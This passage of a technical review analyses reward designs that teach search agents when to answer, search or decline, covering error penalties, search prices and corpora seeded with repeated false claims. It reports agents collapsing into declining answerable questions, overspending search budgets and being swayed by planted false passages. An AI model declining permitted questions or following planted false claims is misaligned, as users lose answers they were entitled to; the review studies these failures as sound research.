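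Over nine question sets, the 7-billion-parameter KbPO agent had an average failure rate of 58.0%, compared with 69.3% for Search-R1. But the failure rate is 100% minus the sum of the F1 score and the decline rate, so an agent that declined every question would have a failure rate of zero.

The 3-billion-parameter KbPO agent had an average F1 score of 21.6% and declined 14.1% of the questions, which leaves a failure rate of 64.3%. Search-R1's failure rate was 72.2%, so if it almost never declined, its F1 score was about 27.8%. If we also treat F1 as accuracy, KbPO gave about six fewer right answers and eight fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Search-R1. That is an improvement only if the penalty λ for a wrong answer is more than about 0.8.

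The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' claim that the agent declines more on harder questions. It declined 25.6% of questions in MuSiQue and 2.8% in 2WikiMultiHopQA, but its F1 score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was only 26.7%, so most of its answers there were wrong. It also declined fewer questions in PopQA, which covers less famous subjects, than in TriviaQA (7.8% against 16.1%), although its F1 score was lower on PopQA (19.1% against 44.0%).

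The alignment reward improved the answers themselves. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter agent's average F1 score on five of the sets fell from 28.1% to 20.8%.

### Showing the agent how to choose

A reward at the end of an attempt gives little guidance on how the agent should have reasoned. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) adds examples from a teacher, which is the same model with a hint in its prompt. The hint contains the memory measures, the score of the passages and the prescribed behaviour. The agent learns to match the teacher's reasoning word by word without seeing the hint.

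How closely the student has to match the teacher depends on the label. When the right response is to decline, the student learns the teacher's many ways of reaching that conclusion. When both sources are good, it learns mainly the teacher's most typical reasoning. For the remaining labels, the method mixes the two objectives. KbSD also penalizes declining when at least one source is reliable.

KbSD reduced the average failure rate from 58.0% to 41.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.3% to 47.6% with the smaller one. These figures again count every decline as a success, so the reductions could reflect better answers, more frequent declines or both. In a test on five question sets, the smaller agent's failure rate was 61.9% without the teacher, 49.1% when the student always learned to cover the teacher's range of responses, and 46.5% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore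 didn't depend on matching the objective to the label. The results without the teacher were identical to KbPO's on all five sets, so the comparison doesn't show what the new penalty for declining contributed.

The agent still searched more than it needed to when its memory was sufficient. One question stated that HMAS *Platypus* belonged to the Royal Australian Navy and asked which organization had operated the submarine HMAS *AE1*. The agent searched ten times before it answered that it was the navy. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave a closer link between memory and the search budget to future work.

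If KbSD uses KbPO's scores, its reward encourages this behaviour. The judge gives an empty search record a score of 0, so answering a known question without searching earns an alignment reward of at most 0.2. Finding good passages and combining them with memory earns 1. The reward has no penalty for searching, and even with SAAS's penalty of 0.05 per search, it would take 16 searches to cancel the 0.8 difference. In the submarine case, the passages scored 0.496, just below the 0.5 needed to count as good.

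### Outdated labels and a fallible judge

KbPO and KbSD measure the starting model's memory once and use the resulting labels throughout training. Tang and colleagues found with SAAS that such labels go out of date during training and lower accuracy. If an agent learns a fact after KbPO has labelled it unknown, the agent can lose reward for relying on that fact.

The labels can also be wrong from the start. Some questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA offer two options, such as which of two people died later. A model that picks at random gets at least three out of five right half the time, so half of these questions would count as known. The stability measure helps filter out random answers, but it does not catch a model that picks the same option every time, whether right or wrong.

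The judge also introduces errors. Its instructions define a score of 0.5 as partial information, insufficient to answer the question, yet passages with that score count as good. The reward then favours relying on passages that the judge has scored as insufficient.

Another difficulty is that the judge classifies the agent's summary, which may not match its answer. In one of KbPO's printed cases, the agent was asked which of two films has the younger director. The search returned text about medical awards, and the agent wrote in its summary that the results were irrelevant, then chose the right film. Feng and colleagues present this as justified trust in memory, but under the judge's instructions, a summary that reports missing information counts as declining. The agent may also have guessed, with an even chance of being right.

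To test the judge, Feng and colleagues compared three large language models on 35,583 training examples and found correlations above 0.87. Models can share mistakes, however, so a comparison with people is more informative. Sun and colleagues asked three people whether passages contained the information needed to answer 100 questions. GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority view in 93% of cases, compared with 76% for checking whether the passage contained the answer string. This result supports using a model to judge passages, but not necessarily to classify an agent's behaviour.

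### Training on edited corpora

Yang and colleagues avoid the memory labels and the judge by editing the corpus. For each training question, they identify the primary passage that states the answer and the articles that lead to it. They then know which response is right after each edit, and a program can check whether the agent retrieved the passage.

| Edit | What the agent can find | Right response |
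|---|---|---|
| Copied evidence | The primary passage and paraphrases of it | The original answer |
| Repeated false claim | The primary passage and up to eight unsupported copies of a wrong answer | The original answer |
| Repeated true claim | The primary passage and up to eight unsupported copies of the right answer | The original answer |
| Rewritten evidence | A primary passage that now states a different answer | The new answer |
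| Deleted evidence | No passage that gives the answer | Decline |

The true and false claims have the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't learn to recognize false claims by their style or to distrust a claim because it appears often.

In one test question, the agent had to say what year a client of the architect William Flannery entered the publishing business. The corpus contained eight copies of a false claim that the year was 1890. Search-R1 searched once, read the claim and answered "1890". The EchoSpec agent also saw the copies, but it found Flannery's article, which named William Randolph Hearst, and then looked for Hearst's article. On its third search, it found the primary passage and answered "1887".

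TrustRAG, a method that filters out suspicious passages, deleted the copies, but the agent using it still declined to answer because it had never retrieved Hearst's article.

An untrained agent rarely makes searches like these, so Yang and colleagues began with a warm start. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model a hint naming the articles to find. They kept 3,582 trajectories in which the model either reached the primary passage and answered correctly, or declined after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. They then trained the agent on these trajectories with the hints removed. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempted each question six times with the original corpus and six times with an edited one.

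### Rewarding the answer and the evidence separately

The EchoSpec reward has an error penalty of λ = 0.1:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, primary passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Declining when the evidence has been deleted | 1 |
| Declining when the question has an answer | 0 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

A lucky guess therefore earns a quarter as much as a supported answer. If the question is answerable and the agent has retrieved the primary passage, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the probability of being correct is above 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. Without the passage, that threshold rises to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1) = 0.29.

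These thresholds assume that the agent knows the question is answerable. In training, one in eight attempts used a corpus with the evidence deleted, where declining earns 1. Suppose the agent has not found the primary passage and puts the chance of deletion at one in eight. Declining then earns 0.125 on average. To match that, a guess needs a 73% chance of being right when the question is answerable. The actual threshold should be higher, because a failed search makes it more likely that the evidence was deleted.

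The agent can also earn a bonus for reaching evidence:

0.3 × (1 if it retrieved the primary passage + 0.5 × the share of linking articles it retrieved).

In the Hearst example, finding only Flannery's article earns a bonus of 0.15, and also finding the primary passage raises the bonus to 0.45. The agent keeps the bonus whether it then answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to the expected reward for answering and for declining, so the threshold between them doesn't change. But it does make searching more valuable. A search with a 50% chance of reaching the primary passage adds 0.15 to the expected reward, even if it doesn't change the agent's response.

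Yang and colleagues don't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, because that can cancel λ. When they kept the division, the agent declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

### Why an error penalty was not enough

Yang and colleagues tested their agents on 1,114 multi-hop questions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns are for a corpus with eight false copies, and the last is for one with the evidence deleted. "Switched" is the share of the agent's correct answers with the original corpus that changed to the false answer when the copies were added.

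| Training | Reached primary passage | Right | Switched | Declined, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 5.5% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| Exact-match reward | 15.9% | 8.1% | 67.7% | 1.4% |
| Error-penalty reward, no warm start | 9.4% | 5.2% | 69.4% | 32.5% |
| Warm start only | 21.0% | 13.9% | 47.2% | 33.1% |
| Full EchoSpec | 25.8% | 16.7% | 28.9% | 37.6% |

The third row matters most for reward design. An error penalty alone restored some declining, but the agent reached the evidence in 22.1% of trajectories, compared with 31.2% for an agent trained on exact match. These rates cover questions that each agent could answer with the original corpus. Each comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain.

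Eight passages that agree leave the agent with little doubt. If it is almost certain of the false answer, neither a small penalty for wrong answers nor another search seems to matter. If it is uncertain, the penalty should in theory make it search more, but it can also decline without looking further.

The penalty made the agent better at using the evidence it found, but not at searching for it. When the agents retrieved the primary passage, the one trained with the penalty switched to the false answer in 24.5% of cases, compared with 33.7% for the exact-match agent. When they missed the passage, both usually switched (84.5% with the penalty and 81.9% with exact match).

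Requiring more searches doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent has to learn both where to look and which passage to believe. When the program forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it reached the primary passage in 29.5% of trajectories, more often than EchoSpec. But it still switched on 55.5% of the questions it had answered correctly with the original corpus, and it was right on only 11.0% of all questions. It used some of the extra queries to look for confirmation of the false answer.

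Yang and colleagues then changed parts of EchoSpec. The first three columns again show results with eight copies of a claim, which is false in the first two columns and true in the third.

| Version | Reached passage, false copies | Right, false copies | Reached passage, true copies | Declined, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EchoSpec | 25.8% | 16.7% | 31.3% | 37.6% |
| No error penalty | 28.7% | 19.5% | 32.2% | 20.6% |
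| Full reward for unsupported right answers | 26.5% | 16.9% | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| No evidence bonus | 26.2% | 15.8% | 30.1% | 40.7% |
| Warm start from the 7B model's own examples | 23.5% | 11.4% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| The same, with no evidence bonus | 20.5% | 9.0% | 24.7% | 43.1% |

As before, removing the penalty led the agent to find the evidence slightly more often and decline less. Giving the full reward for unsupported right answers made a difference mainly with true copies. This is to be expected, because the agent can get the right answer there by repeating a claim, and it has less reason to look for the source when an unsupported answer gets the full reward.

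The bonus had little effect after a warm start with examples from the larger model. It helped more when the 7-billion-parameter model had generated its own examples, which were presumably worse. The warm start itself contributed far more than the bonus, so the EchoSpec agent learned to find evidence mostly from the examples. Except for the full version, the first four rows come from single runs, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

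The agent became better at resisting false claims, but not much better at recognizing missing evidence. It declined 37.6% of questions when the evidence was deleted and 27.8% when it was intact. This gap of about 10 points is at the upper end of what Yang and colleagues had found before this training. The same method worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, which declined 52.5% with the evidence deleted and 25.0% with it intact, though in a single run. Resistance to false claims also depended partly on which model wrote them. The Qwen agent's switching rate was 19.0% when the claims came from the model that had written the training claims, and 38.8% when they came from a different model.

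On seven ordinary question sets with an unedited corpus, the EchoSpec agent answered 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. Its precision was higher, at 47.1% compared with Search-R1's 38.4%. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 35 fewer right answers and 220 fewer wrong ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if λ is at least about 0.16.

### A retrieval bonus that did not help

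An earlier test found no benefit from rewarding an agent for finding evidence. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave an agent an extra reward of 0.1 if its answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the reference answer. They trained it on ordinary questions with an unedited copy of Wikipedia.

| Model and training method | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with it |
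|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, group-relative | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, group-relative | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the agent already learns to search well from the reward for correct answers, because useful passages lead to correct answers. A separate experiment supports this. When the search tool returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching, even though no reward was based on the passages' relevance.

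The explanation is plausible for an unedited corpus, where a passage that states an answer is usually right. But in EchoSpec's corpora, the agent can find eight passages that state an answer without finding any evidence for it. If the copies are true, it can even earn a correctness reward this way. Rewarding the agent only for finding an answer therefore does not teach it to find evidence in these corpora, because that is a separate skill.

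But the corpora can't be the whole explanation, because the bonuses also work differently. Jin and colleagues give theirs only when the answer is wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter agent already earned 0.4 for a wrong answer in the right format, and the bonus raised this to 0.5. A right answer still earned 1, so the gain from reading the evidence correctly shrank from 0.6 to 0.5. EchoSpec's bonus leaves that gain unchanged, because the agent receives it whether the answer is right or wrong.

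The two programs also detect evidence differently. A string check would accept any passage that mentions the reference answer, even one that repeats a true claim without support. Yang and colleagues check for the specific passage that settles the question and reward finding the articles that lead to it, even if those articles don't contain the answer.

EchoSpec's own results are another reason for caution, because its bonus added little after a good warm start, even with edited corpora. Nobody has tested the same bonus on both kinds of corpus. The evidence so far suggests the bonus is most useful when the agent would otherwise rarely reach the right passage, and when earning it doesn't make a wrong answer more acceptable.

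### Rewarding evidence that the agent can use

Finding the right passages doesn't help if the agent can't extract the answer from them. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) therefore splits the work between a searcher, which collects passages, and a generator, which reads them and either answers or declines. One model plays both roles in the main experiments, but each role has its own reward.

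| Passages | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 |

The searcher keeps its reward when the generator misreads good passages, and the generator isn't penalized for a failed search if it declines to answer. With Qwen3-8B and an unedited copy of Wikipedia, this design averaged 47.2% on seven question sets. Rewarding the searcher for correct final answers gave 45.6%. Rewarding it for sufficient passages alone gave 45.0%, because the searcher improved faster than the generator's ability to use what it found. An evidence reward can therefore help on an unedited corpus too, if it takes the generator's ability into account.

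The scheme can still teach the generator to decline too often. Suppose the passages are sufficient with probability q, and the generator then answers correctly with probability p. Answering earns qp on average and declining earns 1 − q, so answering is better only if

q > 1/(1 + p).

A good generator with p = 0.9 should answer if it is at least 53% sure that the passages are sufficient, while a weak one with p = 0.25 should be at least 80% sure. Early in training, when it is still weak, the generator therefore does better to decline unless the evidence looks very clear. The searcher then earns nothing for passages that were sufficient but difficult, and the generator gets little practice at reading them.

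Park and colleagues counter this by adding irrelevant passages to sets that already contain the answer. These examples are harder to read, but the evidence is still sufficient, so declining earns no reward. Without these examples, the generator answered less often when it should have answered, and average accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Park and colleagues switched declining off when they measured accuracy, so the drop came from the generator having learned to read difficult evidence less well.

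This remedy leaves the credit for declining unchanged and gives the agent more examples in which declining is wrong. It targets a different cause of over-declining than BAPO and AWA-RL, which adjust the credit. A developer could combine the two approaches, though nobody has yet tested this.

The check for sufficient evidence is weaker than it appears in the reward table. It counts the evidence as sufficient if any passage contains the reference answer or if the generator's answer matches the reference. A lucky guess after a failed search therefore earns the full reward, which is the problem this kind of reward is supposed to solve. Park and colleagues recommend testing better checks, and they acknowledge that real search results may be misleading as well as irrelevant. Practice with irrelevant passages may teach a generator to find an answer among them, but it doesn't train the generator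 to reject a false answer repeated in eight passages.

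## Comparing agents under stated prices for errors and searches

An agent that declines more often may be better or worse, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. Researchers often combine accuracy and precision into one score instead of stating a penalty for errors, but such a score includes an implicit penalty.

### The error penalty inside a combined score

Liu and colleagues compare BAPO, which rewards a decline only when every attempt fails, with its rivals on a score called reliability. If D is the decline rate,

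reliability = (1 − D) × precision + D × accuracy.

Precision equals accuracy divided by 1 − D, so the first term is the accuracy and the whole score is accuracy × (1 + D). For AWA-RL, which gives each question its own decline credit, Zhang and colleagues use RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. By the same substitution, RA-F1 equals 2 × accuracy / (2 − D).

Suppose instead that an agent's payoff is its share of right answers minus λ times its share of wrong ones. Turning a wrong answer into a decline then gains λ, and turning a right answer into a decline loses 1, so the ratio of gain to loss is λ. The same ratio shows which penalty a combined score implies. For RA-F1, with A for the share of right answers, the gain per answer is 2A/(2 − D)² and the loss is 2/(2 − D) − 2A/(2 − D)². If W is the share of wrong answers, the implied penalties are:

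- λ = A/(1 + W) for RA-F1
- λ = A/(W + 2D) for reliability

At the setting Zhang and colleagues prefer (γ = 0.2 with a warm start), RA-F1 implies a penalty of 0.529/1.279 = 0.41, which corresponds to an answering threshold of 0.29. The penalty can never exceed 1, so RA-F1 is unsuitable when an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

The penalty for errors implied by reliability also changes with the agent's results. For BAPO's 7-billion-parameter agent, it is 1.06 on HotpotQA and 0.31 on MuSiQue. Errors therefore count less on MuSiQue, the harder set, where the agent makes more of them.

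The choice of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, can reverse a ranking. The next table re-scores the 3-billion-parameter versions of BAPO as right answers minus λ times wrong answers, per 100 questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and decline rates.

| Version | Reliability | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 51.3 | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| Without the test for different answers | 50.1 | 25.2 | 7.0 |
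| Without that test or the delayed start | 49.0 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| Fixed credit of 0.5 for every decline | 44.8 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

At λ = 1, the ranking is the reverse of the ranking by reliability. The fixed credit, which Liu and colleagues say makes the agent far too conservative, scores higher than full BAPO once the penalty exceeds about 0.64.

### AWA-RL's agents at stated penalties

The same calculation for four of AWA-RL's warm-started agents, again from published figures, gives these average payoffs per question:

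| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for declining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.334 | 0.116 | −0.320 |
| Adaptive credit, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | **0.390** | 0.250 | −0.029 |
| Adaptive credit, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 0.379 | **0.299** | 0.140 |
| Fixed credit of 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 0.368 | 0.297 | **0.156** |

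At a penalty of λ = 0.5, the preferred agent (γ = 0.2) scores 0.390 and the fixed-credit agent 0.368, but at λ = 1 the fixed-credit agent scores higher, with 0.297 against 0.250. Of the four agents, the one without credit is best for penalties below 0.15, γ = 0.2 from there to about 0.59, γ = 1 from there to about 1.1, and the fixed-credit agent above that. Once the penalty passes 3.1, declining every question would score higher than all four.

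Zhang and colleagues' preferred agent falls behind at λ = 1 because of its γ setting, since the same adaptive method with γ = 1 does as well as the fixed credit. Comparing the methods themselves requires matching decline rates. A developer could reach any decline rate between those of two fixed-credit agents by sending each question to one of them at random. Per 1,000 questions, the adaptive agent with γ = 0.2 gives 28 more right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones than such a mixture with the same decline rate. Both differences shrink to 9 at γ = 0.5 and 6 at γ = 1. With 1,000 test questions from each of three sets, differences of 9 or 6 could be chance.

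Which agent scores higher also depends on the mix of questions. At λ = 1, the agent with γ = 0.2 is slightly ahead of the fixed-credit agent on HotpotQA (0.465 against 0.455) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.357 against 0.347). It loses overall because of MuSiQue, where it scores −0.073 against 0.091 and would have done better to decline every question. A developer whose users ask questions like MuSiQue's less than about 6% of the time would still do better with γ = 0.2.

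### Turning money and delay into a search price

A developer can derive both prices from three amounts of money: what a right answer is worth compared with a decline (v), how much worse a wrong answer is than a decline (e), and what one search costs (k). Then

λ = e/v, c = k/v and a = 0.

Agents can be compared on a scale that gives no credit for declining. Any scale with a decline credit a below 1, an error penalty λ and a search price c ranks agents the same way as one with no decline credit, an error penalty of (λ + a)/(1 − a) and a search price of c/(1 − a).

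If declining passes the question to a person who will answer it correctly, a right answer from the agent saves only that person's time and the wait. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues value a successful search the same way, by the human's fee and the expected delay it avoids. Cheap human help therefore makes v small and λ large. If handing over a question costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $30 more than handing it over, λ is 15 and the agent should answer only if it is at least 94% sure.

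The cost k includes the search fee, the tokens the agent reads and writes, and the delay. Suppose a search has a $0.005 fee and uses 5,000 tokens at $1 per million, which adds another $0.005. If someone paid $27 an hour waits four seconds for the result, the delay adds $0.03. The total is then $0.04, three-quarters of it from the delay, and with v = $2 the search price is 0.02.

When some searches are much slower than others, a single c is too crude. The reward in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) therefore subtracts one amount for each retrieval and another for the total time the retrievals take. A single c can be enough when searches differ mainly in tokens. Ning and colleagues calculated that, at their reference price, knowing how much a search would help on each question would add 2.48 points over the best single choice for all questions. Also knowing each question's actual token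 use would add only another 0.01 of a point.

The published AWA-RL results don't include search counts, so they can't show which agent is best once searches have a price. At a price of c = 0.02 per search, the 0.022 lead of γ = 0.2 over the fixed credit at λ = 0.5 would disappear if the γ = 0.2 agent made 1.1 more searches per question than the fixed-credit agent.

### Models' decisions compared with the best possible ones

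In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues measured how well models decide when to use a tool. They tested six open models and GPT-5.5 on three tasks with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model. The best possible result comes from choosing, in hindsight, the better of the first two conditions for each question.

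In one task, the model writes a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. GPT-4o splits each paragraph into separate claims and checks them on the web, and the score is the share that are correct. The percentages in the table show how often the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
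| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The models' own choices fell 5 to 18 points short of the best possible score. Part of that gap is probably due to noise, because the best possible score is calculated by picking the higher of two noisy scores, which overstates what any decision rule could achieve.

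Which policy scores better depends on the search price, c. Mistral never searched, but assuming one search per question, it would have done better by always searching unless c was above 0.13. GPT-OSS-120B searched on only 30% of the questions and scored four points lower than if it had searched on all of them, so its own choices were better than always searching only if c was above about 0.06.

On another task, a set of 314 short factual questions, searching every time lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 57%. When allowed to choose whether to search, it searched on 49% of the questions and got 66% right. If the choice had been made with hindsight, searching on 11% would have been enough to reach 76%.

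Wu and colleagues then gave the model a budget of $10,000 for the whole set of questions and stated a price per search call, ranging from nothing to the entire budget. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they systematically overspent. At $50 a call, the budget covers 200 of the 500 entities, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often exceeded it even at higher prices. When the prompt left out the number of calls remaining and the models had to work it out, none of them kept to the budget.

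A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations was better than the models themselves at choosing where to use a limited number of searches. With searches allowed for 40% of the entities, using them where the classifier rated the need highest raised the scores of five of the six open models by two to five points and left GPT-OSS-120B's unchanged. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it ranked all the questions before any searches were made, while the models used up their searches in the order the questions arrived.

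The study does not examine declining. A response with no checkable claims, such as a refusal, scores 0, the same as one in which every claim is false.

### Both prices together

No published study seems to have varied the search price and the error penalty together while letting the agent decline. *DeepStress* (2026) comes close. Its score combines credit for not answering with the cost of searching, but it takes its cost formula from Xie and colleagues, including the weight of 500 tokens per search that looks far too low, and it warns that other search tools would need different weights. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results at four stated error penalties, but its models reason without searching. Other studies vary only the price of a tool or keep both prices fixed.

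| Study | Price of a search or tool | Error penalty | Credit for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Five token prices | None | None |
| Ding and colleagues | Varies by question | None | Cannot decline |
| Feng and colleagues, on choosing tools | Two levels | None | Cannot decline |
| Di Gioia | One level | One level | 0 |
| *Certainty-Guided Reasoning* | None | Four levels | 0 |

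How two agents compare can depend on a single price. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng and colleagues found that a simple tuned threshold performed about as well as their trained method at a price of 0.12 per unit of tool cost, but the trained method had a clearer lead at 0.20.

Varying both prices would show whether trained agents respond to them jointly, as an ideal agent should. In the earlier worked example, raising λ first encouraged searching and then ended it. Whether training produces this reversal is unknown.

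### Choosing the prices and checking the agent

A developer can combine these results into a procedure:

1. Estimate v, e and k for the intended use, and convert them into λ and c. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 1 for help with homework and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which put the answering threshold at 0.5 and 0.99.
2. Score every candidate agent as right answers − λ × wrong answers − c × searches, on questions in the proportions that users ask them. Include the policies of always declining, which scores 0, and always searching before answering. Repeat the scoring with λ halved and doubled, because the estimate of harm is usually rough.
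3. Choose the rewards for training by trial, and don't assume that they should equal the prices used for scoring. For an ideal agent, a fixed decline credit of 0.2 is equivalent to λ = 0.25. Yet at λ = 0.25, AWA-RL's warm-started agent with that credit scores 0.420, while the agent with no credit scores 0.443 and the one with γ = 0.2 scores 0.459.
4. Before training, check whether always answering would lose points, which happens when λ exceeds accuracy/(1 − accuracy). For an agent that is right 30% of the time, the limit is 0.43. Above it, the risk of collapse into declining is higher, and a warm start or a delayed decline credit becomes more important.
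5. Test the trained agent separately in each of the four situations, because a good average can hide a failure in one of them.

| Situation | Test questions | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Questions it reliably gets right with the tool removed | Right answers with almost no searches |
| Search would find the answer | Questions it never gets right without the tool, with the source in the corpus | Right answers, with the source among the results |
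| Search will not find it | The same questions with the source hidden | Many more declines than with the source present, after a few searches |
| The question has no answer | Unanswerable questions, each paired with a similar answerable one | Declines on the unanswerable ones only |

In the third situation, an agent that often declines both when the source is hidden and when it is present shows only general caution, as did the untrained model that Yang and colleagues tested.

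The test should also include misleading passages, because an agent that declines when it finds nothing may still accept a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a small Phi model answered 26.7% of a set of Natural Questions when the passages contained no evidence and 81.7% when they were misleading. The strictest of five policies reduced the average answer rate with misleading passages to 13.3%, but agents answered only 33.4% of questions when the passages held the full evidence. Yang and colleagues' results suggest also varying the number of false passages. Agents reached the real source in 53% to 72% of trajectories when the corpus contained one copy of a false claim, but in only 20% to 31% when it contained eight.

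Finally, the developer should change the prices and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. An agent trained at one fixed λ generally needs retraining for another (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, 2026). Training an agent to follow a threshold stated in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, equivalent to tripling λ from 1.9 to 5.7, reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control model whose training reward ignored the threshold, so training with a reward that depended on the threshold had not taught the model to respond to it.

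The search limit needs the same test. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from eight actions to sixteen, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that knew the limit answered at the new deadline. They made about twice as many calls to a failing source but were right no more often. If an agent behaves like this, the surrounding program can impose a stopping rule. Making Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after it had judged five results in a row useless raised its average success from 50.1% to 59.8%. Where errors carry a large penalty, the program should also let the agent decline at that point.
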